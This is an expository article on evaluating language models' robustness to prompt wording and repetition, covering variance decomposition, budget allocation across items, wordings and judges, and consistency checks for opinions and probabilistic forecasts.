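Subtracting the full noise floor can remove too much. When a context has a large effect on a question, chance is as likely to increase the measured change as to reduce it, so it adds little to the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction isn't an unbiased estimate. To check the worst-tail figures, they use half of the answers to find the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure how far accuracy fell on them. If accuracy on a question fell only by chance in the first half, it should recover in the second. This method gives a loss of 61.7 points for Mistral-Large-3 and 15.6 for gpt-5.5, both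 higher than the adjusted figures.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Random variation weakens correlations, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether it could hide a real one. They split each model's MMLU-Pro answers in half and found that the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. The measurements were reliable enough to detect a modest correlation between models. A list of fragile questions made with one model would be of little use for testing another.

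A model's uncertainty helps predict which questions its answers will change on, but measuring both from the same answers overstates how much. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66. It fell to 0.21 when they used separate answers, because the two measurements no longer shared the same random errors.

The main results come from models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so they probably overstate the problem for models that reason at length. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered its adjusted instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. But for gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, worst-tail degradation was no lower at high reasoning effort than at medium.

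### Applying the design to rewordings

Zhang and colleagues changed the text before a question and never its wording, so their results don't measure phrasing invariance. But a tester could use almost the same procedure to do so:

1. Write ten rewordings of each question and check that they keep its meaning and answer.
2. Ask the original wording 20 times and each rewording at least twice, with the same settings throughout.
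3. Calculate the instability and worst-tail degradation.
4. Estimate the noise floor by resampling the 20 answers to the original wording.

It also helps to mix the requests together, so that a change in the company's servers doesn't affect one wording more than another. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) did something similar for its rerun baseline. It ran 50 prompts 30 times each in four model set-ups within a single day, alternating between the set-ups.

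The procedure needs one more change, because Δᵢ is an average over all the contexts and opposite effects can cancel out. If a model were right half the time under the original wording, always right under five rewordings and always wrong under five others, its average accuracy would stay at 50% and Δᵢ would show no change. Strings of random letters may all affect a model in much the same way, but a formal rewording and a casual one could easily have opposite effects.

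To avoid this, a tester can compare agreement within and between wordings. If the model is right with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another, two answers to the same wording give different results with an average probability of *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Answers to different wordings do so with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The difference between these is

extra disagreement = (*p* − *q*)²

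If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, two results differ an average of 33% of the time when the wording is the same and 42% of the time when it changes. The extra 9 percentage points equal (*p* − *q*)², or 0.3². If the wording has no effect, this extra disagreement averages zero, so it needs no further correction for chance. Two answers per wording are enough to estimate the extra disagreement over a large set of items, but not for a single item.

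*JudgeSense* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for language model judges, subtracting their agreement on repeated prompts from their agreement on reworded ones. Rewording changed their verdicts more than repetition did, especially when they gave ratings instead of choosing between options. The study doesn't interpret results for judges whose repeat agreement is below 0.90, because rewording can't lower agreement as much when it is already low.

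Repeated sampling also shows the size of a wording effect, which greedy decoding can exaggerate. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of the correct option in a two-option question from 51% to 49%. Accuracy falls by only 2 points under repeated sampling, but the greedy answer changes from right to wrong. If the product will use greedy decoding, however, its users will see that change, so the tester should use greedy decoding too.

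None of these methods can detect a faulty rewording, because a model may fail on it every time, as it may when wording has a real effect. Adding meaningless text before a question avoids this risk because the question stays the same. With rewordings, the largest repeatable changes are most worth checking by hand.

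## Deciding how many questions, wordings and judges to use

Asking the original wording 20 times and ten rewordings twice each takes 40 answers per item, so a test of 1,000 items needs 40,000 answers from every model. Few testers can collect that many, so they have to choose among more items, more wordings, more repeats and, for open-ended answers, more judges. The best choice depends on which of these causes most of the variation, and on whether the tester wants a precise average or a measure of consistency.

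### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. For results marked 1 or 0, it equals *A*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the accuracy. The five-item table in the previous section has an accuracy of 60%, so its variance is 0.24. Some of this variance comes from differences between easy and hard items, and the rest comes from items whose results change with the wording.

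| Item | Share of wordings right | Squared distance from 0.6 | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The variance is 0.14 between items and 0.10 within items, for a total of 0.24. So 42% of the variance lies within items, although every wording has the same accuracy.

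With many wordings, the share of items on which two of them disagree is about twice the within-item variance, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy. If half the total variance lies within items, two wordings disagree on about 25% of items when accuracy is 50%, but on less than 5% when accuracy is 95%.

### Early tests with many prompts

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues criticised the habit of testing every model with a single instruction template. They had GPT-3.5 write new templates for 25 tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task. They also used human-written templates for another 14 tasks. In total, they collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models.

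Tiny changes sometimes had large effects. One small model's score rose from 4% to 65% when the instruction to create a word without a given letter ended in a colon instead of a full stop. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. But 175 templates make more than 15,000 pairs, so the most extreme pair is a poor guide to a typical one. Most of the models were also small and are now very old.

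Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three scores for different users. The first is the maximum, a model's accuracy with its best template, which suits a developer who will build one template into a product. The researchers advise checking that template on new items, because the best of 200 scores is partly luck. The second is the average accuracy across templates, which suits a company reporting on a new model. The third multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average, so a model with a best score of 80% and an average of 60% gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.64.

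All three start from the accuracy of whole templates, so they miss flips that cancel out, as those in the five-item table do.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance of newer models' results. The team, mostly at Meta, tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen 3 families on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They made 15 kinds of change to the prompts, in four groups:

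- Word-level changes add typos or spaces, drop small words such as "of", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o change the vocabulary, change the syntax or reword freely.

DOVE, an earlier dataset that Eliya Habba and colleagues published in 2025, also contains models' predictions under many prompts. Romanou and colleagues report that it varies the layout and instructions but does not include paraphrases or break down the variance.

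Each word in the typo setting has a 50% chance of getting a typo, so the team checked whether people could still answer the questions. For each of the four riskiest word-level changes, three experts read 35 examples from each benchmark and GPT-5 checked 100. GPT-5 found five failures in 2,400 examples and agreed with the experts 94% of the time. The experts also rated about 98% of the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5.

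For each group of changes, the table gives the largest loss of accuracy from any single change, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts included no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
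| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The study's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, comes from the smallest Llama model when the prompt was enclosed in quotation marks. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, about the level expected from guessing. When the prompt also included worked examples, accuracy was only 10.7%. Random guessing would do better than that, so the scoring software probably failed to find an answer in many of the model's replies.

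Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 lost 5.66 points, but paraphrasing may not be the cause. Ten quite different changes, from a persona to spaces around punctuation, each lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, so a difference in set-up between the original run and these runs could explain much of the loss. GPT-5's loss under paraphrasing also varied greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

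A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting each benchmark under each change as one case. Even one swap between neighbours counts as an altered ranking. After free rewording, the average rank correlation was 0.89, which for six models is equivalent to two pairs of neighbours being swapped.

Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Three of the word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it. On HumanEval, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because models copied broken words from the prompt into their code. A program containing "i nt" instead of "int" won't run, even if its logic is right.

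### One run per prompt

Romanou and colleagues found that about half of the variance was within items for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, the within-item share was over half. They suggest that these benchmarks no longer separate models well by knowledge, so the models differ mainly in their sensitivity to the prompt. Guessing could also explain the GPQA result, since the questions are very hard for the smaller models and a guess can easily change.

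These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because the team ran each prompt only once and so couldn't separate out run-to-run variation. Repeating each prompt makes it possible to split the variance three ways:

total = between items + between wordings of an item + between repeats of a wording

Anand (2026) reports in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that the service passing requests to the models was storing their replies, and at first it returned an identical stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats. A tester who didn't notice this would conclude that the models had no run-to-run variation.

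The share within items also depends on which changes the tester chooses. Heavier typos would raise it, so it can be compared only between models tested on the same set of changes. Like other right-or-wrong measures, it also misses switches from one wrong answer to another.

### Which errors shrink

Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where a student's mark may depend on the examiner and the choice of questions as well as on the student. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that older methods put all measurement error into one term, while this theory estimates a separate variance for each source. After measuring those variances in a first study, researchers can predict how precise a different design would be, such as one with fewer questions and more examiners.

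Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this to language models under the name "total evaluation error". For a test with *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repeats, the variance of the average score is, in reduced form,

variance of the average = σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(judge)/*M* + σ²(item × wording)/(*NV*) + σ²(item × judge)/(*NM*) + σ²(wording × judge)/(*VM*) + σ²(repeat)/(*NVMR*)

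This sum leaves out temperature and combinations of three or more sources. The item × wording term covers cases where a wording makes some items harder and others easier. The square root of the sum is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the average the tester wants to know.

| Source of variance | More items | More wordings | More judges | More repeats |
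|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Shrinks | Same | Same | Same |
| Wording | Same | Shrinks | Same | Same |
| Judge | Same | Same | Shrinks | Same |
| Item × wording | Shrinks | Shrinks | Same | Same |
| Item × judge | Shrinks | Same | Shrinks | Same |
| Wording × judge | Same | Shrinks | Shrinks | Same |
| Repeat | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |

If a tester uses only one wording and one judge, three of these terms stay the same however many items there are. The usual confidence interval leaves them out, so it keeps getting narrower as items are added. Messing showed this with votes from Chatbot Arena. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one set of instructions contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time. Coverage was reasonably good with 100 comparisons because the intervals were wider.

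### Why two studies disagree about prompts

On MMLU, Messing attributed 80% of the variance of the average to the questions and only 2.7% to the prompts. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. These results can't be compared directly with those of Brittlebench, where over half of MMLU's variance came from changes to the prompt, because the two studies changed different things and calculated different quantities.

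Messing kept the benchmark question and the form of answer the same across prompts and varied only the surrounding instructions, whereas Romanou and colleagues often altered the question itself. Messing's low figure also depends on excluding a fifth prompt. That prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran too long and the system cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

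Brittlebench also splits the variance of single results, while Messing splits the variance of an average over many items and prompts. Suppose a large benchmark has the same variances as the five-item table, with 0.14 between items and 0.10 within them. The wordings all have equal accuracy, so the within-item variance is entirely item × wording. If the tester averages over four wordings, the variance of the average is

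0.14/*N* + 0.10/(4*N*) = 0.165/*N*

The within-item part is 0.025/*N*, or 15% of the total, compared with 42% among single results. Both calculations use the same model and the same answers.

Flips that cancel out in the average still matter to a user who asks one question and gets one result. Messing's 2.7% is therefore reassuring for estimating MMLU accuracy but is weak evidence about phrasing invariance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also attributes little variance to prompts, but this too is weak evidence about phrasing invariance, because the paper compared three prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, rather than rewordings of a question.

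### Spending 2,000 answers

Suppose a tester can afford 2,000 answers from a model and has an answer key, so no judge is necessary. A small pilot gives these variances:

- 0.14 for items
- 0.0004 for wordings, which means that a wording typically shifts the total score by 2 points
- 0.08 for item × wording
- 0.02 for repeats

With 1,000 items, two wordings and no repeats, the variance of the average is

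0.14/1,000 + 0.0004/2 + 0.08/2,000 + 0.02/2,000 = 0.00039

The standard error is the square root of this, about 2 percentage points. The table compares six ways to spend the same budget.

| Items | Wordings | Answers per wording | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 points |
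| 500 | 1 | 4 | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 points |

Of these designs, asking 1,000 items under two wordings gives the most precise average. Asking 500 items four times in the same wording gives the least precise, because repeats reduce only the smallest source of error. This ranking depends on the pilot results. If a wording typically shifted the total by 1 point instead of 2, asking 2,000 items in one wording would be slightly more precise, with an error of 1.48 points against 1.55 for 1,000 items under two wordings.

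A design with 2,000 items under one wording can't measure consistency, because each item has only one result. The last design in the table is the best of the six for this purpose, even though its average is less precise. It is the only one that uses different wordings and also repeats them, so it can separate the effect of wording from chance. With these variances, two answers to the same wording would give different results on 4% of items, and two answers to different wordings would do so on 20%, so wording accounts for 16 points of disagreement. With 500 items, the 95% margin of error on the 20% would be at most about 3.5 points either way.

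Messing ran a similar comparison on MMLU with a pool of 200 questions. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design based on a pilot, which added new questions first and new prompts once the questions ran out. At large budgets, the pilot-based design also had about half the error of asking each question once with one prompt. Much of that advantage arose because asking each question once used up the pool and left the extra budget unused.

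### One benchmark or all similar questions

The item term in the formula applies when the tester wants to generalise beyond the items in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

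If the goal is benchmark accuracy and the model answers every question, no error comes from the choice of items, so the first term disappears. In the budget example, if the benchmark had exactly 500 items, the standard error with four wordings would fall from 2.1 to 1.2 points. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when there isn't enough evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

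NIST's *New Report*, which announces the report, recommends that testers state which accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. It also notes that more trials per question make estimates of generalized accuracy more precise. The report itself demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. The model can narrow the intervals further, but only if its extra assumptions hold.

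The same model separates variance between questions from variance within them. The systems averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on any single question were more consistent for the tables than for the fallacies, but performance varied more from one table question to another. NIST describes the variance within a question as reflecting inconsistent performance on that question, so it doesn't measure phrasing invariance. A tester could add a term for wording to the method.

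### How many judges

In open-ended tests, the choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else. Messing studied AILuminate, a benchmark in which judges decide whether a model's reply is safe. Three judges assessed 141 replies from four models, using several versions of the judging instructions. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but 12.4% came from judges responding differently to the same change in wording.

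Using three judges and three sets of instructions instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five sets of instructions and eight repeats raised the cost to 120 times the original but reduced the error by only another 5%. The three judges aren't a random sample of all possible judges, so another panel could give different results.

A strict judge matters less when the goal is to compare models. If it marks every model down by half a point, the safety score changes but the gaps between models don't. What matters then is whether some judges favour particular models. Anand measured this with about 350,000 grades from nine judges, and calculated reliability as

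reliability = real variance between models / (real variance between models + error variance)

A reliability of 1 means that differences between the models' average grades are entirely real. With one judge, adding items removes every source of error except that judge's preferences for particular models, so reliability has a ceiling. On questions from MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 for the full panel of nine judges, which included a deliberately weak one. For the six current judges it was 0.798, just below the conventional target of 0.8.

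Reaching 0.8 with 30 MT-Bench items would take 25 judges from the full panel. But by Anand's formula, three judges would be enough with unlimited items, because much of the error at 30 items comes from models doing better on some questions than others.

Changing how judges work can help more than adding judges. When Anand replaced a general grading scheme with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on the same material. Asking judges to compare two replies in both orders raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986. One judge making comparisons may therefore be enough for a tester who only wants to rank models, though that judge could still have preferences that the whole panel shares.

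## Testing consistency where there is no answer key

Most of the measures so far begin by marking each answer right or wrong. Nobody can do that for a matter of opinion, or for a forecast until the event has happened, and an open-ended writing task has too many good answers to list. A tester can still compare a model's answers with one another. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of the figures is wrong, and we can tell without waiting for the outcome. Consistent answers can still all be wrong, so these comparisons can reveal errors but can't rule them out.

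### Opinions under five rewordings

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and five rewordings of each. One of the researchers read all the rewordings and corrected about 7%. The models could answer only Yes, No or Neither, and ran at temperature zero.

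The study's main measure is the share of a question's five answers that match the most common one. DeepSeek Reasoner scored highest, at about 91%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet close behind. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

A model can score 91% and still change its answer on many questions. A question whose answers split four to one scores 80%, so an average of 91% could mean that 45% of the questions had one answer that differed from the other four. If the changes were concentrated in fewer questions, the share of questions affected could be as low as 15%. A model that chose between Yes and No at random would score 69%.

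Alhetelah and Ahmad also used kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure agreement between answers to the original and reworded questions. It was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. They interpret the low values as greater sensitivity to wording. But kappa can also be low when a model gives almost every question the same answer, just as it can be for a very accurate model. These two models agreed with each other on 92.9% of prompts, which would fit this explanation.

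The rewordings are also hard to check without an answer key. One original question is whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students", and one of its rewordings is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favours small fees with generous grants could reasonably answer No to the first and Yes to the second.

### Questions that invite a Yes

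In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions to expose particular habits. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, and they added mild or stronger phrases that seek agreement, as "right?" does at the end of a question.

Many of the models said Yes more often when the question sought agreement. They had particular trouble with antonyms. Replacing only one word in a question with its antonym reverses the answer, so a model that says Yes to "Is this bridge safe?" should say No to "Is this bridge dangerous?" A model that tends to agree may say Yes to both. Takayama and colleagues found signs of some of these habits in models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. Later training didn't fully remove them.

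The answer scale can matter as well as the question. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* tests this with 1,235 opinion questions, each with five reworded answer scales and six orders of the options.

### When noise hides a model's values

Researchers also give language models surveys designed for people, to see which country's values a model's answers most resemble. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions on topics such as religion, trust and abortion. Each model answered one prompt ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine its random choices). It also answered each question under 30 sets of instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated

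noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across instructions) / spread across models

Dividing the standard deviation of a model's own answers by the standard deviation of different models' average answers gave a ratio above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). In those cases, the model's own answers varied more than the average answers of different models did, so one answer is weak evidence of how that model differs from the others. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

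The ratio is deliberately strict because it adds the two kinds of noise together. If each is 0.6 and the spread across models is 1, the ratio is 1.2. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is only 0.85, so some of the 49 cases might pass under that calculation. The ratio also depends on which models are in the study, since an ordinary amount of noise gives a high ratio if the models all give similar answers.

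A low ratio doesn't guarantee that each model is consistent, either. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had one of the lower typical ratios, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first under 25 of the other 29 sets of instructions.

These instructions surrounded the survey question without changing it, so the study doesn't measure phrasing invariance. It does include one reworded question. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused to answer the survey's question about how important God is. The median ratio was 1.45 with their wording and fell to 0.95 when they restored the original.

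Refusals need separate treatment. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 sets of instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded those cases because counting identical refusals as identical answers would have made the model look perfectly consistent.

### Probabilities that have to add up

Forecasts allow stricter tests than opinions, because the laws of probability connect the answers to different questions. The simplest law is that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. By those figures, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It would then pay $1.10 and get back $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

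Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find mistakes in systems that might one day outperform the people checking them. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 four kinds of forecasting test:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1 (175 pairs).
- A question and its three rewordings should get the same probability (104 questions).
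- Forecasts for successive years should move only in the possible direction. For example, the number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall (50 questions).
- Probabilities for two related events should obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) (51 sets).

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score was above 0.2. The table shows the share of strong violations.

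| Model | Negation | Rewording | Successive years | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much better on the first three tests but not on Bayes' rule. The columns aren't directly comparable, though. A negation violation counts as strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. The Bayes score is a square root, so a difference of only 0.04 between the two sides of the equation counts as a strong violation.

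Fluri and colleagues also asked the same questions four times without rewording them. Run-to-run variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test, so most came from the change in wording.

They then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only five of the 104 questions, but there is no sign that reducing one kind of inconsistency reduced the other.

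### Ten checks on one scale

A fixed gap in probability can be trivial or serious. The pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, both miss a total of 1 by 0.1. But in the second pair, one answer implies that the negation has an 11% chance and the other gives it 1%, which is a far bigger disagreement for anyone placing bets. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts under a standard set of market rules. If *p* is the probability given to an event and *q* the probability given to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

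−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The profit is 0 when *p* + *q* = 1. It is about 0.01 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. Violations of other laws of probability can be measured in the same unit, so Paleka and colleagues could compare ten checks. They counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01.

The table gives the failure rates for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on questions from forecasting websites. The last column shows whether a forecaster that gave every question a probability of 50% would pass.

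| Requirement | o1-mini failed | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | Passes |
| P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | Passes |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | Passes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | Passes |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | Passes |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | Passes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | Fails |
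| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | Fails |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | Fails |
| P(A) = its average over B and not B, weighted by their probabilities | 47% | Passes |

O1-mini failed the rewording check almost as often as the negation check. Its negation failures may therefore have come less from the word "not" than from probabilities that shift whenever the question is reworded or asked again.

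A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks without any knowledge of the world. Paleka and colleagues point out this weakness for three of those seven. The two checks based on conditional probabilities, which this forecaster fails, also predicted accuracy best. Forecasters that did worse on the two-event version tended to make less accurate forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Few forecasters were tested, and better models tend to do better on everything, so checking consistency can't yet substitute for measuring accuracy.

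### Newer forecasters

Inconsistency is still easy to find in more recent systems. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. The average squared error on negation was 0.047. A single pair of probabilities with that error would add up to about 0.22 more or less than 1, such as 0.61 for an event and 0.61 for its negation.

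They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revise the forecasts together. The table compares this with other ways of repairing the forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a negative change means better accuracy.

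| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations: totals that should equal 1 | Change in violations: events that imply one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Adjustment to consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

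In the last row, the forecasts are perfectly consistent but worse. Averaging ten runs removed about half the violations, which suggests that much of GPT-5.1's inconsistency was run-to-run variation rather than a failure of logic.

Training a model to forecast can also improve its results on some consistency checks and worsen them on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast events reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15% overall, but its results on negation got worse.

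The size of the violations depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities and whether the questions share a conversation. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a negation error of 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B when the probability came from the model's first token, but 0.122 when the model stated a probability in words. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test forecasts both in separate chats and in a single chat. The single chat is an easier test because, with its earlier answer of 0.6 in the context, the model only needs to subtract to get 0.4 for the negation. Separate chats more closely resemble different users asking related questions.

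### The model that always says No

A model that answers "No" to every question passes any test that only checks whether its answer stays the same when a question is reworded. To catch such models, a tester also needs to alter some questions in ways that should change the answer.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a framework for testing language software, in 2020. It includes invariance tests, in which the tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output. It also includes directional expectation tests, in which the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

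To test whether a model's opinions are consistent, a tester could ask "Should university be free for all students?" in five wordings, then ask "Should at least some students have to pay for university?" A model with a settled view should give the same answer five times and the opposite answer to the last question. A model that always says No passes the first part and fails the second. A model that picks Yes or No at random, with equal probability, gives five matching answers about 6% of the time and passes both parts about 3% of the time.

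The second question has to be the exact opposite of the first. "Should students pay the full cost of university?" wouldn't work, because someone who wants a modest fee would say No to both. A model that always answers Neither would pass the test, since Neither is a consistent reply to a question and its opposite, so the tester should also report how often each model gives a definite answer.

Some directional tests don't catch constant answers. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The test is useful for finding absurd decisions like these, but a program that always refused bail would pass, because only a change in the wrong direction counts as a failure. To catch that program, the test would also need pairs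 of cases so different that the decision has to change.

### Do two written answers mean the same thing?

Comparing free-text replies takes another step, because two replies can make the same point in different words. One method turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the lists are. *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering* describes a consistency measure of this general kind, based on the semantic similarity of a model's outputs. Such measures can overrate the similarity of replies that share vocabulary. "Take this medicine with food" and "Don't take this medicine with food" give opposite instructions, but they may get a high similarity score because they are about the same topic and use almost the same words.

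A judge model can instead check whether both replies mean the same thing. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, used a judge to measure how consistent the meaning stayed when prompts changed in tone, structure or persona. This method can handle the medicine example, but the judge's mistakes affect the consistency score.

Suppose a share *a* of the pairs of replies really do match in meaning. The judge recognises a matching pair with probability *t* and wrongly accepts a pair that doesn't match with probability *f*. The measured agreement is

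measured agreement = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*

If *t* is 95% and *f* is 20%, a model whose replies match 90% of the time scores 87.5%, and one whose replies match 70% of the time scores 72.5%. The judge's mistakes shrink the difference between the models from 20 points to 15. A tester can estimate *t* and *f* by having people label a sample of pairs, then solve the equation for *a*. This works only if the judge is equally reliable on both models' replies, which the tester should also check using the labeled sample.

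### Creative tasks

In creative writing, users often want different replies to the same prompt, so a tester can compare the quality or number of ideas instead of their meaning. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model, for 12,000 replies in total. Software counted the ideas and rated their originality from 1 to 5. The table shows how much of the variance came from each source.

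| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the prompts' effect on originality came from asking for something different, so the 36.4% doesn't show that originality depends heavily on phrasing. Originality rose with each of three prompts, one telling the model that it was the most creative person, another telling it to avoid generic ideas, and a third suggesting that it think across different fields. Four other prompts made minor changes to the basic request, such as rewording it or adding typos, and originality stayed about the same.

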